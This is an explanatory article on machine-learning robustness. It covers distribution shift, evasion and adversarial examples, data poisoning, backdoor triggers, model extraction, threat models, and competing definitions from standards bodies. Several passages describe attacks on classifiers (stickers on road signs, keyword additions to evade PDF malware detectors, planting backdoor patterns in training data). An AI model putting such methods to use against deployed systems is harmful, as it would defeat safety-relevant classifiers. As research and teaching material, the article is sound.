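# Robustness in machine learning: its definitions, and whether evasion attacks belong to reliability or to cybersecurity

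## How a trained model can fail after deployment

Robustness in machine learning usually means that a system continues to perform well when conditions change. Natural robustness is the ability to withstand changes that arise without an attacker, such as bad weather, worn equipment or new habits among users. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand inputs that someone has altered to make the system err. Researchers, standards bodies and lawmakers disagree on whether "robustness" alone covers both, and on whether such an attack shows that a product is unreliable or breaches its security. Understanding this disagreement requires knowing how a model acquires its abilities and what its developers can find out about it before they release it.

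### Training and testing

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Here is an invented example. A classifier receives a photograph of a road sign and returns "stop", "give way", "speed limit 50" and so on. Nobody writes rules for it by hand. Its developers collect photographs, label each with the correct sign, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters (numbers, often millions of them) until its answers agree with the labels as well as possible. The algorithm measures disagreement with a loss function, which is small when an answer is right. For n photographs x₁ … xₙ with labels y₁ … yₙ, it looks for the model f with the lowest average loss:

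(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

*Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) describes this average as an estimate of the expected loss over the whole distribution of inputs, which nobody can measure directly. A distribution here is a statistical source that determines which signs turn up, how often, from what distance and in what light. The training distribution produces the data a model learns from, and the deployment distribution produces the inputs it receives in use. The estimate rests on the assumption that the two distributions are the same and that every photograph is drawn from them independently. Statisticians call this assumption "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.

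Developers then test the model on photographs that they kept out of training. Suppose the road-sign classifier gets 970 of 1,000 such photographs right, all of them taken in clear weather. If the i.i.d. assumption holds, developers can use sampling theory to estimate the model's accuracy on all photographs of this kind at 97%, give or take about one percentage point. Low error on new draws from the training distribution is called i.i.d. generalisation. A good test score is evidence of it, but doesn't measure accuracy on photographs from any other source.

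### Distribution shift

Now the car drives into fog. The developers took all their training photographs in clear weather, and on 1,000 photographs of signs in fog the classifier gets 900 right. The signs and the model are the same, but the distribution has changed. A difference between the training and deployment distributions is called a distribution shift. During training, the model learns whatever patterns went with the right labels in the training data, and some of those patterns, such as sharp edges, may disappear in fog. Ben Braiek and Khomh give similar cases: signs under heavy snow when the training photographs came from a region where it rarely snows, patient populations whose make-up changes over the years, and scanners that differ between clinics.

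Accuracy can fall even when the shift in the data is hard to see. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested models on new test sets for two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, built by following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11% to 14% on ImageNet, although the experiment involved no adversary and no intended change of conditions. The paper concludes that accuracy fell because the models could not cope with slightly harder images, rather than because years of tuning had fitted them to the old test images. The models ranked in almost exactly the same order on both tests, so the old scores were still useful for choosing a model, though they overestimated how often it would be right.

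The score is even less useful for predicting performance under a larger shift. The developers could not have predicted from the 970 that the model would score 900 in fog. It could as easily have scored 960 or 400, and they would have had to test it on photographs of signs in fog to find out.

### Evasion attacks

Fog obscures every sign in the same way regardless of the classifier's weak points, but a person can search for those weak points. An evasion attack is an input designed to make a trained model err, without changing the model or its training data. Such an input is called an adversarial example, and it is often an ordinary input with a slight alteration. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these alterations as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Researchers often test such attacks on road signs. *Adversarial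 Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an experiment in which black and white stickers made a classifier misidentify real road signs.

A small worst-case alteration can cause far more errors than a larger random one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared designed alterations with random ones on several small networks for recognising handwritten digits. One of these networks made no errors on its training images and misread only 1.64% of the test images. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, distortions computed for that network, averaging 0.058, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of strength 0.1 caused no errors on the same images, and noise of strength 0.3 caused errors on 5% of them. A developer who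 tested the network only on noisy images could reasonably have concluded that it was stable.

Attackers outside the laboratory seldom compute such fine changes to an input. In one study reported by Vassilev and colleagues, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that collect passwords) had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simply cropping, masking or blurring images. In another case, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used wigs to get fake driving licences past a face-recognition service as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

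The developers of the invented classifier fix a list of permitted alterations and apply the most damaging one to each of 1,000 photographs. The classifier gets 150 right, compared with 970 in clear weather and 900 in fog. An engineer who expects fog but no deliberate tampering would quote 900 as its robustness, while one who expects someone to add stickers would quote 150. Either might prefer to report the fall from 970. The choice depends on which changes should count and how large a loss is tolerable, and people in the field disagree on both.

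### Poisoning and extraction

Evasion and data poisoning are two of several ways to attack a model. A spammer who misspells a telltale word to get a message past a trained spam filter is using evasion. Data poisoning means planting misleading messages in the data from which the filter learns. Vassilev and colleagues describe a poisoning attack by Nelson and colleagues, who trained a filter on messages that were labeled "spam" but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter then began to block legitimate mail. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's filter in a similar way.

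A backdoor attack is a form of poisoning that resembles evasion. For example, an attacker adds a small pattern to some training photographs of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". Later the attacker puts the same pattern on a real stop sign so that the model misreads it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the inputs after deployment. The sticker on the sign would look just like an evasion attack, but it exploits a weakness the attacker put into the model rather than one left by ordinary training.

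In model extraction, an attacker sends queries to a model, records the answers and uses them to build a copy. The original model is unchanged. The copy only needs to perform about as well on the same task. Attackers often extract a model to prepare for evasion, because they can test altered inputs on the copy in private.

### Threat models and the aims of security

A claim that a model withstands attack means little until one knows which attacker the claimant has in mind. A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history and survey of the field, set out what it has to specify:

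- Goals. The attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer, and may want it for chosen inputs or for all of them.
- Knowledge. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything, including the model's parameters. In a black-box attack the attacker can do little more than send inputs and see the answers. Grey-box attacks lie in between.
- Abilities. The attacker may be able to alter training data or only inputs, and there are limits to the alterations. Someone who disguises a malicious program, for instance, has to leave it able to do its damage.

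The figure of 150 in the road-sign example applies to one such threat model, in which the attacker counts any error as success, can find the most damaging alteration for each photograph, and uses only alterations on the permitted list. An attacker who needed every stop sign to be classified as a speed limit could not succeed more often and would probably succeed less often. Keeping the parameters secret helps less than one might expect. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and Biggio and Roli point out that every attacker knows something about the system, since anyone can guess that a sign classifier was trained on pictures of signs.

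Biggio and Roli also list the kind of security violation among the attacker's goals. Security engineers traditionally distinguish three aims. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody improperly alters data or behaviour, and availability means that legitimate users can use the system when they need it. Attacks are usually assigned to these aims as follows.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Stage | Aim at stake |
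|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Designs an input to the finished model | Deployment | Integrity |
| Data poisoning | Alters the training data | Training | Integrity or availability |
| Model extraction | Copies the model from its answers | Deployment | Confidentiality |

Biggio and Roli's 2017 version of the scheme had no entry for attacks on availability that work through inputs alone. The 2025 version by Vassilev and colleagues lists energy-latency attacks, in which inputs make a model use excessive power or time.

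Evasion fits a little awkwardly under integrity, because the attacker has altered nothing that the owner stored or installed. Biggio and Roli place it there because the attacker gets past the system while it keeps working normally for everyone else. Vassilev and colleagues do so because the attacker forces the system to perform against its intended objectives. This second reason is broad, and whether it makes every successful evasion a security breach is disputed.

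### Two origins

Biggio and Roli date the earlier of two lines of research on evasion to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few well-chosen words could get spam past a filter and leave the message readable. These filters were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight and added the weights up, so a spammer only had to change the words with the largest weights first. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) extended the attack to non-linear classifiers, including neural networks. The second line began in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found that neural networks for image recognition fail on images with changes too small to see, and coined the term "adversarial examples".

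Biggio and colleagues started from a security concern, that standard evaluation assumes a stationary distribution while spammers and malware writers change what they send in response to the defence. Their main experiment tested detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Removing content from a PDF tends to break it, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector, and an attacker who had trained a substitute detector on just 100 files did only slightly worse than one with full knowledge. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, because the attack follows the slope of the detector's score, which was almost flat for many files. Once the researchers also made the altered files more like legitimate ones, the attack succeeded against neural networks too.

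That correction had a precedent. Biggio and Roli recall that Šrndić and Laskov tested their own non-linear PDF detector in 2013 and found that the most aggressive evasion they could devise worked on only 0.025% of malicious files. The rate was low because the attack was suited to linear detectors, though they credited the detector's non-linearity. Šrndić and Laskov later used the method of Biggio and colleagues to show that non-linear detectors were vulnerable too.

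Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what neural networks learn, not to defend against an attacker. According to Biggio and Roli, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to another class, expecting to see something meaningful change, such as the background or the shape of the object, but almost nothing did. This was a puzzle about generalisation, because a network that does well on new images should give the same answer for two images that a person cannot tell apart. They also hoped to use adversarial examples to improve the networks. Mixing them into training brought a digit classifier's error on ordinary test images below 1.2%, against about 1.3% with the best standard technique they cite. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise report a lower error on the ordinary test set, which is a measure of generalisation rather than of resistance to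 attack.

The difference in purpose shows in the mathematics. Szegedy and colleagues take an image x and a wrong class l, and look for the smallest alteration r that produces the error:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

Biggio and colleagues give the attacker a budget d_max and let the attacker spend it. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, they look for the version x that the detector scores as most harmless, where g is the detector's score for malice and d counts the changes:

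minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

An attacker has little reason to stop at the smallest alteration that works, since the defender could defeat it by moving the detector's threshold slightly. Biggio and Roli therefore call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal. They accept minimal alterations for studying how sensitive a model is, but want its security judged by attacks that use the full budget. The road-sign figure of 150 is a full-budget result. It counts the photographs that the model still classifies correctly under every permitted alteration, and doesn't show how small an alteration would have been enough for the other 850.

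## General robustness: what must stay stable, against which changes, and by how much

The road-sign classifier gets 970 of 1,000 photographs right in clear weather, 900 in fog and 150 under attack. Whether it is robust depends on the definition, and most published definitions leave out something needed to decide.

### The published definitions

The broadest definition is in *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), a joint publication of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It calls an AI system robust if the system can keep performing at the same level "under any circumstances". According to a note, the wording is broad to avoid excluding hardware failure.

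No system can be robust under "any circumstances". If a classifier makes any mistakes, it could be deployed on a distribution made up only of photographs it gets wrong, where its accuracy would be zero. Even a classifier that never made a mistake would fail if the authorities changed what the signs mean. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical study of the term, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) argue that it makes little sense to require robustness to everything, because some deployment distribution will always lower a model's performance. They cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which show, roughly, that no learning algorithm beats another when performance is averaged over every possible relation between inputs and labels.

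In practice ISO/IEC doesn't apply its definition literally. The assessment procedure in its 2021 report begins by stating goals, including what to test and how to measure success. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft of Part 3 in the same series, repeats the phrase "any circumstances" but requires organisations to describe the intended domain of use, specify the disturbances and set thresholds before they test. It also distinguishes in-domain robustness, which concerns rare or difficult conditions within the intended use, from out-of-distribution robustness, which concerns conditions outside it. For a system that transcribes the German spoken in Germany, a poor microphone is an in-domain condition and Austrian speakers are out-of-distribution. A change in proportions alone can also make data out-of-distribution. If developers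 expect as many women as men but only a fifth of the actual speakers are women, average performance may change even though each recording is ordinary.

The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, takes its definition from another ISO/IEC document and requires performance "under a variety of circumstances". This standard is achievable but low, since a system that works in both sunshine and light cloud would already meet it. The framework also applies the definition to "robustness or generalizability", as if these were one property. Freiesleben and Grote distinguish the two, because i.i.d. generalisation concerns an environment that stays the same, and the looser idea of generalising "out of distribution" doesn't specify which distributions count or how large a loss is acceptable.

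Other definitions rely on the word "unexpected". Ben Braiek and Khomh require stable performance in "varied and unexpected" environmental conditions. According to AI Singapore's *How do I assess model robustness?*, Singapore's governance framework describes robustness as whether a system can function with unexpected inputs. A paper from the International Telecommunication Union's focus group on AI for health applies the word to errors instead. A robust system makes no gross, unexpected errors when its environment changes slightly, or at least handles them harmlessly, for instance by alerting a human operator. The paper starts from the statistician Peter Huber's older definition, insensitivity to small deviations from the assumptions, but argues that it is too narrow because people who work with deep learning often don't know which assumptions they can make.

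To test performance under unexpected conditions, someone must first specify those conditions, so "unexpected" has to mean unexpected by someone or something in particular. For example, photographs of signs in fog can be new to a model whose training data contain none, even though the tester planned for them. Such a test still covers only conditions the tester thought of. The ITU paper borrows the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's distinction between known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and a prepared test can address only the known unknowns.

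| Source | What must hold | Under which changes | Permitted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, 2021 | Level of performance | Any circumstances | Not stated |
| NIST | Level of performance | A variety of circumstances | Not stated |
| Ben Braiek and Khomh | Stable performance | Varied and unexpected conditions | Not stated |
| AI Singapore, on the national framework | Functioning | Unexpected inputs | Not stated |
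| ITU focus group | No gross, unexpected errors | Slight changes of environment | Errors that are minor or handled harmlessly |

### Freiesleben and Grote's definition

Freiesleben and Grote turn these gaps into parts of the definition. The robustness target is whatever must stay stable, and the modifier is whatever changes. The domain is the set of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. With T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance, T is robust to M if

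for every m in D: d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α

Here d measures the distance between the target's initial state and its state after someone has set the modifier to m. The notation do(M) = m comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation and refers to an intervention, as opposed to observing cases where m happens on its own. A car maker that compares its records from foggy and clear days is also comparing different times of year, so it can't tell how much of the difference is due to fog. It can isolate the effect of fog by photographing the same signs with and without it.

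For the road-sign classifier, one could fill in the formula like this:

- T is the share of photographs classified correctly, which is 97% in the initial state.
- M is the weather.
- D contains clear weather and fog.
- d is the difference in percentage points.
- α depends on what the classifier is for.

In fog the share falls to 90%, so d is 7. The classifier is robust if the tolerance is 10 points, but not if it is 3. A tolerance of 10 might be acceptable for an app that adds signs to a map, but a maker of self-driving cars might find even 3 too lenient. Freiesleben and Grote draw the same contrast between a model that supports clinical decisions and one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

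With 1,000 photographs in each condition, treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 5 to 9 points. The result is less certain for tolerances within that range. A developer who has promised a tolerance of 8 points, for example, needs to test more photographs to determine whether the classifier meets it.

Because the formula measures change as a distance, it treats gains and losses alike. If a new camera raised accuracy by 12 points and the tolerance was 10, the classifier would not be robust to the change of camera. Most users would want to count only losses, so they would have to choose a d that ignores gains.

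Freiesleben and Grote's definition also allows the target to be a single prediction or the explanation that accompanies it, and the modifier to be anything that comes earlier in building and using the model, such as the training algorithm. The earlier definitions are extreme or incomplete cases of this one. Read literally, "any circumstances" makes D the set of everything that could happen and sets α to zero. "A variety of circumstances" requires D to have more than one member and leaves α unspecified.

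### Robustness of what, and robustness to what

Someone still has to choose the target and the domain. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for developers who must show that their products meet the robustness requirement in the European Union's AI Act. It separates "robustness of what", the aspect of performance that must stay stable, from "robustness to what", the disturbances the system must withstand. This account is narrower than Freiesleben and Grote's because it covers only performance and changes in input, but it follows the order in which a developer would have to make the decisions.

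A short definition of robustness doesn't help a developer. If a model is robust when small changes in input cause small changes in output, the developer still has to decide what counts as a small change in input and which output matters. A longer definition, on which performance under "some kind of small perturbations" stays similar to normal performance, doesn't specify which perturbations, which performance or how similar. The answers depend on how the system is used, so a definition precise enough to test applies to only one use.

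The choice of performance measure matters because different measures can change by different amounts. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 road signs are stop signs, and the classifier recognises 98 of them in clear weather but only 70 in fog. Its overall accuracy has fallen by 7 points, and its recall on stop signs (the share of actual stop signs that it finds) has fallen by 28. With a tolerance of 10 points, it is robust in overall accuracy but not in recall on stop signs, which a driver would care about most. Tamponi and colleagues give two similar examples. A filter that selects videos for children should above all keep harmful ones out, even if it rejects some harmless ones, while a shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept false alarms.

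To illustrate "to what", they compare two studies of medical image classifiers. Both used convolutional neural networks and measured how well the network separated positive from negative cases before and after a disturbance. In the first, researchers tested a network that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides against six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers trained a network to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on American X-rays. Both could be described as tests of robustness, but a hospital could not infer one result from the other.

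### Problems with the definition

A classifier that answers "speed limit 50" to every photograph can satisfy the formula even with zero tolerance. If a tenth of the signs are speed limit 50 signs, it is right 10% of the time in both clear weather and fog, so the distance is zero. Freiesleben and Grote reply that robustness presupposes i.i.d. generalisation, and that if a model does badly under ordinary conditions, robustness is "the least of its problems". This is sensible, but the formula doesn't include that condition, so a user has to add it, for instance as a minimum accuracy in the initial state.

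Even with a minimum, the definition can fail the more accurate classifier. Suppose another classifier gets 80% right in clear weather, which is above the minimum, and 79% in fog. With a tolerance of 3 points, it passes and the original classifier fails, although the original is right more often in both conditions. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft has the same weakness. It treats robustness as building on existing performance but ranks systems by how little performance they lose, so a buyer who looked only at the loss could choose the worse product.

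Another difficulty is that every condition in the domain counts equally. Suppose the original classifier gets 84% right in snow, and that a car meets snow on 1% of its drives, fog on 19% and clear weather on 80%. Average accuracy over all drives is then

0.80 × 97 + 0.19 × 90 + 0.01 × 84 ≈ 95.5%

which is only 1.5 points below the clear-weather figure. But snow alone costs 13 points, so with snow in the domain the classifier isn't robust at a tolerance of 10. Freiesleben and Grote intend this. For them robustness is an assurance about the worst case in the domain, and one outlier can defeat it, however unlikely. The consequence is that a great deal depends on who draws up the domain. A developer who deletes snow from the list has a robust classifier again without having improved it. The 2025 draft from ISO/IEC has a more candid solution, which is to test each part of the domain against its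 own threshold. In the formula this replaces α with α(m). The developer may then accept a larger loss in snow but has to write it down.

When the target is a single answer, treating all changes alike leads to a logical problem. Hornischer (2025), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers the demand that whenever a classifier gives a particular answer, such as "stop", it gives the same answer for every realistic image within a fixed distance ε. A series of realistic images might gradually turn a stop sign into a speed-limit sign, with each image less than ε away from the one before. If the classifier answers "stop" to the first image, it must answer "stop" to the next, and so on to the last. If such series connect all realistic images, the classifier can meet the demand only by answering "stop" to all of them or to none. If the images fall into separate clusters, it must answer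 "stop" to all or none of the images in each cluster. That would be desirable if every cluster contained one kind of sign, but Hornischer points out that in some tasks differently labelled inputs lie within ε of each other.

Hornischer argues that a definition of robustness is too weak if it lets the distance vary from image to image and be as small as necessary. Neural networks typically compute a score that changes continuously with the image, and a stop-sign detector might output "yes" whenever the score is above 0.9. If an image scores 0.93, the score stays above 0.9 for all images within some small enough distance of it. Every such detector would therefore be robust in its "yes" outputs, however badly its developers had trained it.

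He sees more promise in a probabilistic version, which draws images at random around the original, with similar ones more likely, and requires the classifier to answer "stop" to more than, say, 70% of them. This breaks the chain, because some neighbours may get a different answer. Hornischer accepts the strange consequence that the classifier can count as robustly answering "stop" for an image to which it gives another answer. A tolerance above zero on a target such as overall accuracy avoids the chain in a similar way, because it lets the answer change on some photographs.

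Freiesleben and Grote reject the view that "robustness" is a vague umbrella term for phenomena without a shared structure, because their account captures natural shifts, attacks and unstable explanations alike. But it would fit nearly anything that stays the same while something else changes, including their own everyday example of a coffee machine, so the fit proves less than they suggest. It does show that every claim of robustness has to specify what must stay stable, against which changes, and by how much. This explains why the engineer who quotes 900 and the one who quotes 150 aren't contradicting each other, and why a claim with no domain is incomplete, but it doesn't settle whether attacks belong in the domain.

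A defender of the umbrella view can accept all of that, but it would count against the view if models that became more robust to one kind of change usually became more robust to others too. Researchers have looked for this pattern in image classification, and to do so they needed ways to measure natural robustness.

### Measuring natural robustness

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied fifteen kinds of artificial corruption to ImageNet's test images, including fog, snow, blur, random noise and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Developers are meant to use the corrupted images only for testing, so that the corruptions remain new to the model.

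Some corruptions are harder than others, so a plain average of the error rates would mostly reflect the hardest. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. If E(s, c) is a model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)]

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the fifteen corruptions. AlexNet itself scores 100%, and lower is better.

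Here is a small version for road signs, with invented numbers, two corruptions and an old classifier in place of AlexNet.

| Corruption | New classifier's errors at severities 1–5 | Sum | Old classifier's errors | Sum | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30% | 100 | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60% | 200 | 50% |
| Noise | 20, 30, 45, 60, 75% | 230 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70% | 250 | 92% |

The mCE is the average of 50% and 92%, which is 71%. The new classifier appears considerably more robust, but it may just be better at reading signs. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compute a relative version, which first subtracts each model's error on undamaged images. If that error is 3% for the new classifier and 10% for the old one, their totals over five severities fall by 15 and 50 points respectively, so fog gives 85/150, or 57%, and noise gives 215/200, or 108%. The average is now 82%,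 and noise raises the new classifier's error by more than it raised the old one's.

The same thing happened with real networks. ResNet-50, a much more accurate successor to AlexNet, had an mCE of about 77% but a relative score slightly above 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness in itself had barely changed between the two. Neither score is an assurance in Freiesleben and Grote's sense, because both are averages, and a model could do well on them while failing completely in snow.

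Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, look for the part of a model's performance that ordinary accuracy doesn't explain. Among ordinary models, accuracy on a shifted test set rises predictably with accuracy on the original one. They fit a curve β to this relation, using models trained in the standard way, and define effective robustness as the distance above the curve:

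ρ(f) = accuracy of f under shift − β(accuracy of f on the original test)

In the road-sign case, suppose that ordinary classifiers with between 90% and 100% accuracy in clear weather follow the line β(x) = 2x − 108. (Taori and colleagues rescale the percentages before fitting the line, a step this example omits.) For a classifier with 97% accuracy in clear weather, the line predicts 86% in fog. Its actual accuracy in fog is 90%, so its effective robustness is 4 points. A second classifier, with 99.5% in clear weather and 91% in fog, lies on the line, so its effective robustness is zero. It is still more accurate in fog than the first, which makes it the better choice for a buyer. Effective robustness is useful to researchers who want to know whether a training method improves robustness beyond making the model more accurate in general.

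A developer can also raise effective robustness by making a model worse. A classifier with 90% accuracy in clear weather and 80% in fog has an effective robustness of 8 points, twice that of the original, but is less accurate than the original in both conditions. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is how much a training method changes a model's accuracy under shift. A useful method improves both effective and relative robustness.

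"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including artificial corruptions and natural shifts such as newly collected photographs. Methods that helped against artificial corruptions gave little or no effective robustness to the natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data narrowed the accuracy gap somewhat but left most of it. This supports the view that robustness is an umbrella term, at least for image classifiers of that generation. "Robust to corruption" and "robust to new photographs" have the same form in Freiesleben and Grote's scheme, but success at one was a poor guide to success at the other, so a developer who needed both had to test both.

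ISO/IEC's draft standard of December 2025 describes procedures for such tests but does not set a common pass mark. One method is to run the same test in expected and unexpected conditions and take the difference between the results. Another is to alter inputs one at a time, for example by swapping neighbouring letters in a text, and count how often the output changes. In either case, the organisation must choose its own threshold beforehand and justify it. It must also test meaningful combinations of disturbances, such as fog at dusk for road signs. The draft advises using some of the more elaborate measures, such as an estimate of the smallest alteration that changes an output, only to compare models.

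Tamponi and colleagues had doubted that Part 3 alone would be specific enough for developers of very different systems. They note that the AI Act itself states that agreed benchmarks and measurement methods are lacking, and that a benchmark can become obsolete within months. They propose standards for individual domains, with a list of likely disturbances for each, and a public collection of test methods that developers can add to. A maker of X-ray software could then see what other makers test for, though there would still be no universal threshold.

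### Reliability, resilience and uncertainty

Reliability means performing as required, for a stated time, under stated conditions. A classifier that crashes every few hours in constant clear weather is unreliable. *Robustness*, an entry in a handbook on trustworthy AI, excludes such failures from robustness because they occur under normal operation. Others treat robustness as one part of reliability. ISO/IEC (2023), in Part 2 of the series on neural networks, refers to a quality model for AI systems that lists robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, discuss it as one of several conditions for relying on a model. They also ask whether the model predicts accurately on its training distribution, whether people who use its predictions make good decisions, and whether anyone can inspect how the model reaches its predictions.

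The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because much depends on the conditions stated in the specification. If a classifier's specification covers fog, its errors in fog are failures of both robustness and reliability. If the specification covers only clear weather, the same errors show a lack of robustness, but the classifier still counts as reliable. Whether a specification should include attackers among its conditions is part of the dispute over evasion.

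Resilience overlaps with robustness. NIST's framework describes a system as resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes in its environment, which is close to what some authors mean by robustness. Resilience usually also includes the ability to limit the damage and recover. If a car's classifier does badly in fog, but the car detects the fog and slows down or hands over to the driver, the car is resilient in this sense even though its classifier isn't robust to fog. The terminology isn't settled, however, because some definitions of robustness include such responses. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft accepts a handover to an operator as a way to achieve robustness by organisational means, and the ITU focus group's definition includes handling errors harmlessly. It therefore matters whether "robust" describes the classifier or the whole car.

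Freiesleben and Grote distinguish robustness, which treats all scenarios in the domain alike, from uncertainty estimation, which weights each scenario by how likely it is. The average of 95.5% over clear weather, fog and snow is weighted this way. It can be high even if the classifier fails badly in snow, and calculating it requires knowing how often it snows. Nobody knows how often many other kinds of change occur. Freiesleben and Grote consider robustness more useful for judging a model as a whole and uncertainty more useful for single predictions. For instance, a doctor can give less weight to a prediction that the model marks as doubtful.

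A model's reported confidence is a poor substitute for a robustness test. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft suggests that low entropy across all predictions points to higher robustness, where entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. But a network can be confident and wrong, and its confidence may not hold up in fog. The classifier that answers "speed limit 50" to every photograph has zero entropy if it always answers with full confidence.

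## Adversarial robustness: the worst case within a set of permitted changes

Adversarial risk is the share of ordinary inputs that an attacker could turn into errors by some permitted change. Most research on evasion tries to reduce it. The road-sign classifier made 850 errors on 1,000 photographs under attack, which gives an estimated adversarial risk of 85%.

### The formula

For a model f, adversarial risk is

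E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + δ) ≠ y} ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is an ordinary input and y its correct label. Both come from the distribution on which the model is supposed to work.
- δ is an alteration. For an image it is a list of numbers, one per pixel value, that the attacker adds to the image.
- ‖δ‖ is the size of the alteration, and ε is the largest size allowed. All alterations within this limit make up the perturbation set.
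- 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Here the statement is that the model answers wrongly.
- "max" takes the worst result in the perturbation set, so it equals 1 if even one permitted alteration causes an error.
- E is the average over ordinary inputs.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this quantity robust error. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) reports its complement, robust accuracy. The road-sign classifier has a robust accuracy of 15%.

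Researchers use several norms to measure the size of an alteration. If an attacker changes one pixel value by 3 and another by −4, the ℓ∞ norm of the alteration is 4 (the largest single change), the ℓ2 norm is 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²) and the ℓ0 norm is 2 (the number of values changed). A common limit for small colour images is an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255, which lets the attacker shift each pixel value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A list of permitted stickers is also a perturbation set, though no simple norm describes it.

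Adversarial risk can be much higher than average error. Suppose the developers' list contains 100 permitted changes and the classifier misreads each photograph under only one of them. Average error would be 1% with changes chosen at random, but adversarial risk would be 100% because it is calculated from the worst change for each photograph. An attacker with a single blind attempt would do no better than chance, so the worst case matters most when the attacker can study the model or try many changes.

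Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, cover both measures with one formula. For each input, they take the share ρ of changes that leave the model's answer the same, apply a function H to it, and average the results. If H(ρ) = ρ, the photograph above scores 0.99. If H(ρ) is 1 only when ρ = 1, and 0 otherwise, the photograph scores 0.

This definition deliberately excludes accuracy, so the classifier that always answers "speed limit 50" counts as maximally robust here too. Connecting robustness to accuracy requires the assumption that the changes never alter the true label. Under that assumption, a model with 97% accuracy that keeps its answer under 95% of changes is right at least 92% of the time after a change. Most work on evasion relies on a similar assumption, and the definition of a successful attack depends on whether it holds.

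### Three definitions of a successful attack

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three definitions in use. Each uses a different point of comparison for the model's answer to the altered input. Let x′ be the altered input and c(x) the true label of x.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | The answer changes |
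| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | The answer differs from the original's true label |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The answer is wrong for the altered input |

The formula for adversarial risk above uses the corrupted-instance definition, because y is the label of the original. All three definitions agree if the model labels the original correctly and no permitted change alters the true label. The 2019 paper *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* notes that the corrupted-instance definition is also called "constant-in-the-ball" and the error-region definition is also called "exact-in-the-ball".

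They differ in the following case. An attacker takes a handwritten 3 and adds strokes, within the permitted size, that close its left side, so that anyone would read it as an 8. Classifier A labels the original "3" and the altered image "8", while classifier B labels both "3".

| | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |
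| Classifier B | Attack fails | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |

Classifier A labeled both images correctly, but its second answer is a failure under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. These two definitions differ only when the model mislabels the original image. If a classifier takes a 3 for a 5 and still answers "5" after a harmless alteration, it fails under the corrupted-instance definition because its answer is wrong, but not under the prediction-change definition, because its answer hasn't changed.

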